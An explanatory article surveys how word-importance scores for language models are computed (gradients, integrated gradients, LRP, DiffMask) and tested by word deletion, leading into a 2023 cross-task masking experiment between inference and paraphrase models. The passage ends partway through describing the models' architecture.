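# Testing word-importance scores by masking another model's input: do explanations of language models transfer between tasks?

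## How word-importance scores are computed and tested

An attribution method takes a trained language model, a text and the model's prediction for that text, and gives each word an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model went wrong, companies can offer them as the reason for an automated decision, and researchers use them to study what a model has learned from its training data. There are no known correct scores to compare them with. A prediction comes out of a very long calculation, and several respectable methods give different scores for the same sentence.

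Researchers check the scores indirectly, by deleting words. If a word mattered as much as its score implies, the prediction should get worse without it. Most experiments use own-model masking, which deletes words from the input of the same model that supplied the scores. Cross-model masking takes scores from one model (the source model) and deletes words from the input of another (the receiving model). If the two models learned different tasks, this is a cross-task evaluation. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon ran one in 2023 with a model for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another) and a model for paraphrase identification (deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning). The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on how a method computes its scores and on what the deletion test measures.

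### From text to an output score

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers that stands for the token in all the later arithmetic. In a classifier, the last layer of that arithmetic yields one number $x_k$ for every class $k$, so three numbers for natural language inference. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

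$$p_k = \frac{\exp(x_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(x_{k'})}$$

and the model predicts the class with the largest one.

An attribution method explains one of these outputs at a time, often the raw number $x_k$ rather than the probability. The chosen output is $f(x)$, where $x$ holds the embeddings of the whole text. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so the method computes a value for each number, and the token's attribution score is normally the sum of these values. A word can count in favour of one class and against another, so a sentence has a separate set of scores for every class.

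### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest methods use the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input number. Sensitivity analysis squares the slope,

$$R_d = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

and adds up the squares over a token's embedding. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once, so the method is cheap. A high score means that a small change in the word's embedding would move the output a long way. Squares are never negative, though, so sensitivity cannot separate a word that supports the class from a word that opposes it. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the unsquared slope by the input value and keeps the sign.

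Slopes describe the function only in the immediate surroundings of the input. A network that is already certain may have levelled off there, and the slope is then close to zero for the very words that made it certain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around this by collecting slopes along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

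$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For an image, the baseline can be a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They concede that this input corresponds to no actual text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, although their translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

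The main selling point is a property called completeness. The scores add up exactly to the difference the input makes:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness is useful partly because it lets the user check whether the sum has enough points, but it does not single out one method. Any smooth path from baseline to input gives complete scores, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes an alternative to the straight line. The original paper argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to that paper's uniqueness claims and supplies other sets of axioms. Completeness also has a more serious limit. A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, summarised in *Matryoshka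 Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), shows that a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how the model would respond to nearby changes in the input. Deleting a word is roughly such a change, so completeness does not guarantee a good result in a deletion test.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another route, at first for images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value $f(x)$, calls it relevance, and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $k$ through a connection of weight $w_{ik}$. Neuron $k$ then returns relevance to $i$ in proportion to what $i$ put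 in:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k, \qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$$

A neuron with relevance 2 that received 3 from one input and −1 from another passes back 3 and −1. The signs survive, so a word can end up with a negative score when it spoke against the class. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which is the conservation rule:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

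Actual implementations add a small constant to the denominator, because the formula blows up when the contributions nearly cancel.

Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give a redistribution rule that satisfies it perfectly but assigns every input the same sign as the output, which is absurd for most problems. They present LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs agree on every possible input, because the scores depend on the wiring as well as the function. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient × input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, although a small example shows that the treatment of constants in the network can break the equivalence.

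### An example with two redundant words

Take a film review that contains both "dull" and "boring", and a classifier that needs only one of them to call the review negative. Let $a = 1$ if "dull" is present and 0 if not, let $b$ do the same for "boring", and let the output be

$$f(a, b) = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

With both words present, $f(1,1) = 1$. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a network of this kind to show what they call saturation.

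Near the point (1, 1), the sum $a + b$ is close to 2, well above the ceiling, so the function is flat and both slopes are zero. Sensitivity and gradient × input therefore give each word a score of 0. Deleting one word at a time also gives each a score of 0, because the output stays at $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$. But deleting both words lowers the output to $f(0,0) = 0$, so together they account for all of it.

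Integrated gradients with a zero baseline moves along the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, and 0 after that. Integrating the slope and multiplying by $(1 - 0)$ gives a score of 0.5. "Boring" gets the same score by symmetry, and the two scores add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$, as completeness requires.

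LRP works on a network's structure, so we write the function as a network, $f = 1 - h$, with a hidden neuron $h = \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron outputs 0, so the whole output comes from the output neuron's bias of 1. If the LRP rule leaves each bias's share of the relevance at the bias, no relevance reaches the words and both score 0. If the rule spreads that share over the neuron's inputs, $h$ receives the full 1 and passes half of it to each word.

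| Method | "dull" | "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (squared gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when this word alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, biases keep their share | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, biases spread over inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These methods can give different scores without any error in calculation because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, single deletion measures the effect of removing one word while any word that duplicates it stays, and integrated gradients divides among the words the total change in output between an empty input and the actual one. For a function like $f = a + b$, where each word only adds its own amount, gradient × input, single deletion and integrated gradients all agree. They disagree when words overlap or depend on each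 other, as they usually do in ordinary language. Sometimes no fact determines which method is right. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

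In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against choosing between methods that disagree by how sensible their highlighted words look. The field has largely adopted their terms: plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can have either without the other. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a model's explanation for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

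Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they could take a nice-looking explanation as a sign that the answer is good, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached that answer. An explanation can therefore be useful to people without being faithful. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided correct labels.

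"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" makes two further points that apply to every deletion experiment. First, a list of scores, one per word, can be faithful only if some parts of the input matter more than others and their contributions are independent. The paper calls this the linearity assumption but does not endorse it. The assumption can fail when a text contains both "dull" and "boring", because the effect of deleting one may depend on whether the other remains. Second, the paper argues that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because every explanation simplifies and critics can therefore always find a counterexample.

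### The first word-deletion experiments

In the masking test, an experimenter can remove the highest-scored words to see whether the model's output falls, or remove the lowest-scored words to see whether it stays the same. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) brought both this test and LRP to text from image classification, where researchers had been altering the highest-scored pixels.

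Their classifier, a convolutional network that slides small filters along the text, sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into twenty topics with 80.19% accuracy. For the deletion test, they used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens. They scored the words once, on the complete post, and then deleted them one at a time by setting each word's embedding to zero. In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted words from the highest score downwards. Accuracy dropped fastest with LRP scores, more slowly with sensitivity scores, and most slowly with random deletion, averaged over ten runs. In posts that the network had misclassified, they deleted words from the lowest score upwards. Deleting by LRP score raised accuracy, because the most negative scores marked words that had lowered the network's score for the correct topic. Deleting by sensitivity score had even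 less effect than random deletion.

That last result counts less against sensitivity than it seems to. Words with the lowest squared gradients hardly affect the output, so deleting them should change little. A test that removes low-scored words and rewards an unchanged output would have counted the same behaviour as a success, so which method scores best depends partly on whether the test rewards a changed or an unchanged output.

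Later the same year, a longer study, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), repeated the test with up to 50 deletions per post and three networks whose filters covered one, two or three neighbouring words. LRP again had the strongest effect. The networks with wider filters lost accuracy faster when the top-ranked words were deleted, presumably because each deletion also disrupted the surrounding phrase. It probably helped that the zero embedding already stood for words outside the embedding vocabulary, so the networks had been trained on inputs with such gaps.

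In the longer study, Arras and colleagues also refused to rank their classifiers by deletion curves, because "removing words from a document may affect different classifiers very differently". They doubted that giving the shortened texts to an outside classifier would help. By their account, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas had already tried something similar in a 2014 report. They used gradients from one network to pick out important sentences, gave only those sentences to a separate classifier, and compared its performance with that obtained by random and rule-based selection. For text, cross-model testing is therefore at least as old as word-deletion curves computed on the model being explained.

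Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, tested single sentences instead of posts. Their model was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. It rated film-review sentences on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with ten or more words. LRP beat sensitivity in both of their experiments, and sensitivity again did worse than random deletion when they removed low-scored words from misclassified sentences. Across the whole test set, the words with the lowest sensitivity scores included "into", "that", "a" and "of". The version of LRP in which biases keep their share did slightly better than the strictly conserving version. It gives "dull" and "boring" scores of zero in a toy example,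 but that example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real sentences.

These experiments use accuracy as their measure, as the later cross-task work did. For posts that the network had classified correctly, a fall in accuracy means that predictions changed. For misclassified posts, accuracy also depends on the human label, which Jacovi and Goldberg would rather keep out of the evaluation.

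### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the practice into formulas that many later papers use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to the class $j$ it predicted for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of highest-scored words. Comprehensiveness is the loss of probability when those words go:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

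Sufficiency is the loss when only those words remain:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Good importance scores make comprehensiveness high and sufficiency low. Both metrics can be negative if the model's confidence rises on the shortened text. Neither uses the correct label, so both work equally well for wrong predictions.

The result depends on how many words $r$ contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report an average over several cut-offs, the area over the perturbation curve:

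$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of cut-offs (the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens), and $r_k$ is the set of words up to the $k$-th cut-off. Sufficiency can be averaged in the same way.

The film review shows why the averaging matters. If it also contains a third word that the classifier ignores, integrated gradients ranks "dull" and "boring" above that word, while the gradient scores are all zero, so their order is random. After one deletion the output is still 1 under any order, so both methods get the same result. After two deletions the output is 0 under the integrated-gradients order, while a random order brings it to 0 one time in three. Averaged over zero, one, two and three deletions, the output falls by 0.5 for integrated gradients and by about 0.33 for a random order.

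Results on real data can be close to chance too. On e-SNLI, an ERASER dataset of natural language inference pairs, random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.081 by this averaged measure. Attention weights, which a network uses to mix information between words, reached 0.105, and gradients 0.180. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered copies of the text, reached 0.437. For sufficiency, where lower is better, attention (0.583) did worse than random scores (0.487). LIME's lead is somewhat suspect because both LIME and the test rely on altered inputs. The e-SNLI texts also average only 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs amount to less than one word.

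These numbers allow comparisons between scoring methods on one fixed model, but they are much less reliable for comparisons across models. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) wraps a model in an extra procedure that detects the test's inputs and exploits them. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's classification F1 stayed at 58.2. The procedure works because a text with missing words is recognisably different from a normal one, which is a problem for all masking tests.

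### Attribution for large language models

The same ideas are now applied to models that generate text, where the output to explain is the raw score of the next token. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to trace failures on realistic benchmarks. It takes the difference between the score of the wrong token the model produced and the score of an alternative token, then propagates that difference back to the input. AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation between layers, but the paper uses it because it has done better than alternative methods in tests of faithfulness.

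*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forwards through the model instead, splitting the internal state at every position into one component per input token. At the start, each position holds only its own token's component. The method then passes the components through the layers, keeping the attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from the normal run. It divides each neuron's output among the components according to how strongly each one activates the neuron. At the end, the components' contributions add up exactly to the raw score of the answer. Freezing the activations makes this exact sum possible, but it also means that the scores describe the run that took place, not what the model would have computed without a word.

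Hong and colleagues also used the masking test, masking tokens in factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and in sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. On Llama-2-13b-chat, DePass scored well above gradient and attention methods on comprehensiveness. All methods scored close together on sufficiency, with attention slightly ahead. The scores used the absolute value of the relative change in the answer's probability, so a deletion that raised the probability would count the same as one that lowered it by the same amount.

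A third family of methods learns the scores by training an adjustable mask over parts of the input or the network. It uses gradient descent to find how much the mask can cover before the output changes. The method of Arora and colleagues trains one ranking for all mask sizes together, and it leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It mostly ranks internal components, such as neurons and attention heads, as well as words. Arora and colleagues also prove that the first gradient in their training is a version of gradient × input, and that after one step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are a version of integrated gradients. Differentiable masking (DiffMask), which supplied the scores for the cross-task experiment, is an earlier method in this family.

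## Differentiable masking, the method behind the scores

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) introduced DiffMask in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* The method trains a small network, the interpreter, to hide as many words as possible from the model being explained while keeping that model's output nearly the same. Words that the interpreter leaves in place get high scores. This is a learned form of erasure, which treats a word as irrelevant if removing it does not change the prediction. DiffMask uses gradients only to train the interpreter, whereas gradient × input uses them to compute the scores. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction for mask-learning methods in general. DiffMask also differs from LRP, which passes relevance backwards through the model.

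### Erasure and hindsight bias

Without a trained interpreter, erasure requires searching for the largest set of words that the model does not need for its prediction. A sentence of 25 words has $2^{25}$ subsets, about 33.5 million, and testing each one takes a run of the model. Deleting one word at a time takes far fewer runs, but it overlooks words that duplicate each other, such as "dull" and "boring".

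De Cao and colleagues argue that even a perfect search gives misleading answers. Their example is a small network that receives two query digits, say 8 and 1, and a sequence of up to ten digits, and decides whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Exact erasure keeps only a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s still makes the answer yes. But the network is right on more than 99% of test sequences, which requires counting both digits. The search shows that a single 8 would have been enough for the same answer, but it doesn't show that the network ignored everything else. They call this error hindsight bias.

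They found the same pattern in BERT, a widely used transformer, after training it for question answering. The model had to mark the answer to "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" in a short passage about two teams. Exact erasure kept little more than the answer and dropped even the question. When only the answer is left, the model has hardly anything else to choose, so its choice gives little evidence of how it found the answer in the full passage.

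### How DiffMask builds a mask

The model being explained first processes the whole text as usual. Each of its $L$ layers turns every token's list of numbers into a new list, the token's hidden state at that layer. We write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding $x_i$.

The interpreter consists of $L+1$ small classifiers, one for the embeddings and one for each layer, so a 12-layer BERT gets 13. Each classifier has a single hidden layer of its own. It takes a token's embedding together with the token's hidden state and produces a vote $v_i^{(\ell)}$, where 0 means drop and 1 means keep. The mask for a token at depth $\ell$ is the product of the votes so far:

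$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

A single zero vote drops the token, and later votes cannot restore it. The layer at which a token is dropped therefore indicates how much processing the model needed before its hidden states contained enough information to rule the token out. In the Broncos passage, the interpreter could discard "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team stayed, only after 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers.

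DiffMask then replaces the dropped tokens with a vector $b$:

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Training adjusts $b$ along with the classifiers, and the same $b$ replaces every dropped token in every text. Using a learned vector avoids assuming, as a zero baseline does, that a zero embedding carries no information. Finally, the explained model runs again on $\hat{x}$ with its weights unchanged, and DiffMask compares the new output $\hat{y}$ with the original output $y$.

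Once training is over, a new text needs only one run of the model and its small classifiers. This approach, called amortisation, can save a lot of computing time because the interpreter learns from many texts how to predict a mask, instead of searching for a new mask each time. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a related mask-predicting network for a model that classifies DNA sequences. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes, after which the network produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed about 26 seconds per sequence for each level of the classification, or about a month per level if the sequences run one at a time.

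### Fewest words, nearly the same output

Nobody supplies correct masks for the interpreter to imitate. It learns from the erasure objective, which counts the tokens that remain and limits how far the output may move:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] \leq m \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{D}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the classifiers, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $D$ is a divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The margin $m$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Hard limits are difficult to combine with gradient descent, so De Cao and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda \geq 0$, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

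$$\max_{\lambda} \min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] + \lambda \big( D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] - m \big) \right)$$

$\lambda$ grows when the outputs differ by more than the margin, which puts more weight on bringing them back together, and shrinks when they are within it, which lets training return to dropping tokens. This version uses one $\lambda$ for the whole dataset, so it limits the average divergence, and individual texts can exceed the margin.

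De Cao and colleagues set the margin on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. If the model was originally certain of a class, this divergence equals $-\log \hat{y}_j$, where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability of that class on the masked text. A margin of 0.5 therefore allows the probability to fall from 100% to about 61%, while 0.1, the value in the cross-task study, would allow a fall only to about 90%.

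The limit applies to the whole distribution over classes, so DiffMask produces one set of scores for a text rather than one set per class. The scores also have no sign. In a mostly negative review that contains the word "charming", deleting that word could make the model more confident that the review is negative. That also changes the output, so the interpreter may have to keep the word. LRP would give "charming" a negative score for the class "negative", but DiffMask can score it as high as a word like "dull".

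### Masks of exactly zero that gradients can train

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a count of tokens doesn't have one, because a small change to a classifier's weights usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump by one. A vote that can only be 0 or 1 has the same problem. De Cao and colleagues get around both problems by making the votes random and optimising the average result.

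One standard technique, REINFORCE, draws random masks and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates are very noisy. Another draws each vote from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, called the Concrete distribution. That gives usable slopes but never an exact zero, so no word ever disappears completely. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, had already solved this problem for a different purpose, removing unneeded weights from neural networks. Their Hard Concrete distribution stretches the smooth distribution beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and then cuts off the ends:

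$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad v = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s\,(r - l) + l)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The classifier supplies $\gamma$, which favours keeping the token when it is high. DiffMask fixes the other settings at $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1$. With $\gamma = 0$, drawing $u = 0.3$ gives a stretched value of about −0.18, which the formula cuts to exactly 0, while $u = 0.5$ gives 0.4 and $u = 0.7$ gives about 0.98. Because all the randomness is in $u$, the value has an ordinary slope with respect to $\gamma$ wherever the formula does not cut it off.

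The chance that a vote is not zero also has a simple formula:

$$P(v \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\gamma - \tau \log\frac{-l}{r}\right)$$

With DiffMask's settings, this probability is $\sigma(\gamma + 0.32)$, or 58% for $\gamma = 0$. It changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so the expected number of remaining tokens has a usable gradient, unlike the plain count. Training starts with $\gamma$ near 5, where each vote has about a 99.5% chance of keeping its token, because an interpreter that dropped words before learning anything would converge badly.

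De Cao and colleagues tested the Hard Concrete relaxation against exact erasure on a small sentiment model, using sentences of up to 25 words. They switched amortisation off and optimised a separate mask for each sentence. The Hard Concrete masks matched the best possible solution for 33% of the sentences, against 9% for REINFORCE. So the relaxation approximates exact search fairly well, but exact search has hindsight bias, and this test does not show whether DiffMask avoids it.

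### What a score means

After training, a token's attribution score is the expected probability that its mask is not zero. The mask is the product of several votes, so it is non-zero only if every vote is non-zero. Each vote has its own random draw, so the probabilities multiply. Three votes with keep probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.41. These scores do not add up to the model's output, and a word with a score of 0.8 did not necessarily contribute twice as much as a word with a score of 0.4.

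The definition counts every non-zero value as a kept word because a mask of 0.4, or even 0.01, still lets some of the embedding through. When Berman and colleagues multiplied a DNA classifier's embeddings by mask values between 0 and 1, the model still identified the broadest biological group with 98.39% balanced accuracy, against 99.05% without masks. When they rounded the same masks to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 76.42%, so much of the information had evidently come through partly masked tokens.

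Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, use only the output of the last layer's classifier as their score. They write in one sentence that a non-zero value indicates the token should be masked, but this looks like a slip, since they also define the scores as probabilities that words are not masked.

A masking test that removes the lowest-scored 10% of words, then 20%, and so on needs a reliable order among the scores, but DiffMask does not train for one. Its objective rewards a good division into kept and dropped words at one margin. In a sister method for graphs, the scores ended up close to either 0 or 1, and scores like these leave only small differences for ranking the words within each group. Arora and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of older mask-learning methods, which need a separately trained mask for each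 mask size. In their comparison, training these masks took about 50 times as much computation as training their single ranking. They also call these methods unstable and hard to tune, partly because of the extra penalty on the number of kept components.

### The counting task as a test

The network that compares 8s with 1s is simple enough for De Cao and colleagues to work out what a correct explanation would be. The first layer combines each digit with the query and reduces the result to two numbers. A recurrent layer then reads these pairs in order and passes its final state to a classifier. When De Cao and colleagues plotted the pairs, a straight line separated the query digits from all the others. The first layer therefore picks out the query digits, and the recurrent layer must count them. The correct explanation gives equal credit to the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s and none to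 the rest.

For this test they used a version of DiffMask that masks hidden states instead of input words and needs no product of votes. They measured the distance from the correct answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. If a sequence contains two 8s and one 1, each should get a third of the credit. Giving all of it to one 8, as exact erasure does, yields a divergence of about 0.32. The averages over the test set were:

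| Method | Divergence from the correct answer |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Schulz and others (adds noise to hidden states) | 0.18 |
| Guan and others (adds noise to inputs) | 0.24 |
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |

DiffMask avoids the single-8 solution because its classifiers have to treat all the 8s in a sequence alike. The hidden state of an 8 encodes that 8 is a query digit, but not how many other 8s there are or what the final answer will be. The classifier can therefore only preserve the output across thousands of sequences by keeping both query digits. When the classifier used only the embeddings, which do not yet include the query, DiffMask gave every digit the same score.

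Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) isolated the effect of amortisation with a similar task in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. Their network compared the numbers of edges of two colours in a graph, and their method, GraphMask, had to find the edges relevant to the comparison. They measured success with F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant edges and few irrelevant ones. Amortised GraphMask reached 99.4%, the same method with a separate optimisation for each graph 41.2%, and exact erasure 28.6%. Integrated gradients, which came last in the digit task, did much better in this one, at 90.8%, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues had picked the cut-off that suited it best. The evidence against searching each input separately is therefore stronger than the evidence against integrated gradients.

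Overlapping groups of researchers designed both tasks to expose hindsight bias. Real language models are less favourable to DiffMask. A hidden state in the digit network reflects one digit and the query, whereas every layer of BERT mixes information between tokens. A hidden state near the top of BERT may therefore already contain the answer, and a classifier that uses it can mask any tokens that aren't needed once the answer is known. The question-answering results suggest that this happens, because DiffMask masked more than 95% of the tokens when it used the higher layers and still preserved over 90% of the predictions. Scores from the last layer are probably more prone to hindsight bias than scores from an early one.

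Amortisation has its own risks. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train the mask-predicting network together with a new classifier for the masked inputs. One method recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. DiffMask keeps the explained model fixed, so the model cannot learn such a code, although it must process inputs unlike its training data. The replacement vector is still trainable, though, and when De Cao and colleagues optimised DiffMask for one sentence at a time, the vector adapted to that sentence and the method masked every hidden state in every layer. Sharing the vector across all texts prevents this. A shared interpreter can also be wrong about a particular text, and Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*,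 propose detecting such cases and using extra computation to improve their scores.

### The check on a sentiment model

On a real model, De Cao and colleagues could only check whether masking harmed performance. They trained BERT on 8,544 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, and evaluated it on 1,101 others. DiffMask masked 46.3% of the input tokens, and F1 rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. Masking 67.6% of the hidden states raised it to 38.9%. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states over five training runs with different random seeds.

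An interpreter trained to leave the output nearly unchanged should pass this test, so the result mainly shows that training worked and carried over to new sentences. That is useful to know because it wasn't guaranteed. But the result is poor evidence of faithfulness, because exact erasure would pass too. In the counting task, keeping only a single 8 preserves the answer but misrepresents what the network did. Agreement between seeds has the same weakness. It rules out scores that depend on a lucky run, but the method could still make the same mistake in all five runs.

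F1 also measures only indirectly whether the output stayed the same, because it compares predictions with human labels. A correct prediction that turns wrong can cancel out a wrong one that turns correct. The small rise in F1 means at least some predictions changed, but the share of unchanged predictions would have been more informative.

A comparison with random masks would help too. BERT learned its general knowledge of language by filling in hidden words, so it may cope well with gaps wherever they fall. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran a similar control for a question-answering model. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Removing a random quarter of the kept edges then seriously harmed performance, so those edges did matter. The BERT sentiment check has no such control, so it is unclear from its F1 scores how much performance would have dropped if the same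 number of words had been masked at random.

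## The cross-task masking experiment and its results

Javorský and colleagues compared their masks, which came from a different model, with random ones. They wanted to measure how much each word contributes to the meaning of a sentence, not to explain a model's predictions. Such measurements help with shortening sentences, summarising texts and finding keywords. Normally, people would first have to mark the important words in many sentences to train a program. The researchers hoped to skip that step because a model that can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing has presumably learned which words matter, and an attribution method might recover them.

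The scores had to have three properties. First, content words, such as nouns and verbs, should score higher than function words, such as "the" and "of". Second, a word's score should depend on its context. Third, removing low-scored words should hardly change the sentence's meaning. Nobody can measure the third property directly, so the experiment uses a second model's accuracy as a proxy. If a model trained for another task still answers correctly, the shortened sentence has kept at least the part of the meaning that its task requires.

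### Two models for two tasks

The natural language inference (NLI) model was trained on about 1.05 million sentence pairs: 549,000 from SNLI, 393,000 from MultiNLI and 105,000 from QNLI. SNLI and MultiNLI pair premises with hypotheses and label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. QNLI has only two labels, so Javorský and colleagues treated "non-entailment" as neutral.

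Javorský and colleagues trained the paraphrase identification (PI) model on 394,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora and 80,000 pairs from PAWS. The two sentences in a PAWS pair share most of their words but often differ in meaning because their word order differs. The researchers swapped the sentences in a random half of the pairs to make the two positions equivalent.

The validation sets were 10,000 SNLI pairs and 6,800 Quora pairs, each with equally common classes, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time for NLI and 50% for PI. The PI set contains no PAWS pairs, which probably made the test easier, because careless deletion does the most harm when sentences differ only in small words that change the meaning. In "the dog was bitten by the man", for example, "was" and "by" determine who bit whom.

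Both models have the same design. A six-layer transformer, the encoder, reads each sentence separately, with the same weights for both. The model averages the encoder's outputs over the tokens of each sentence, which gives one list of numbers $u$ for the first sentence and another, $v$, for the second. A single linear layer then computes the class scores:

$$\text{class scores} = W\,[\,u;\ v;\ |u - v|\,] + c$$

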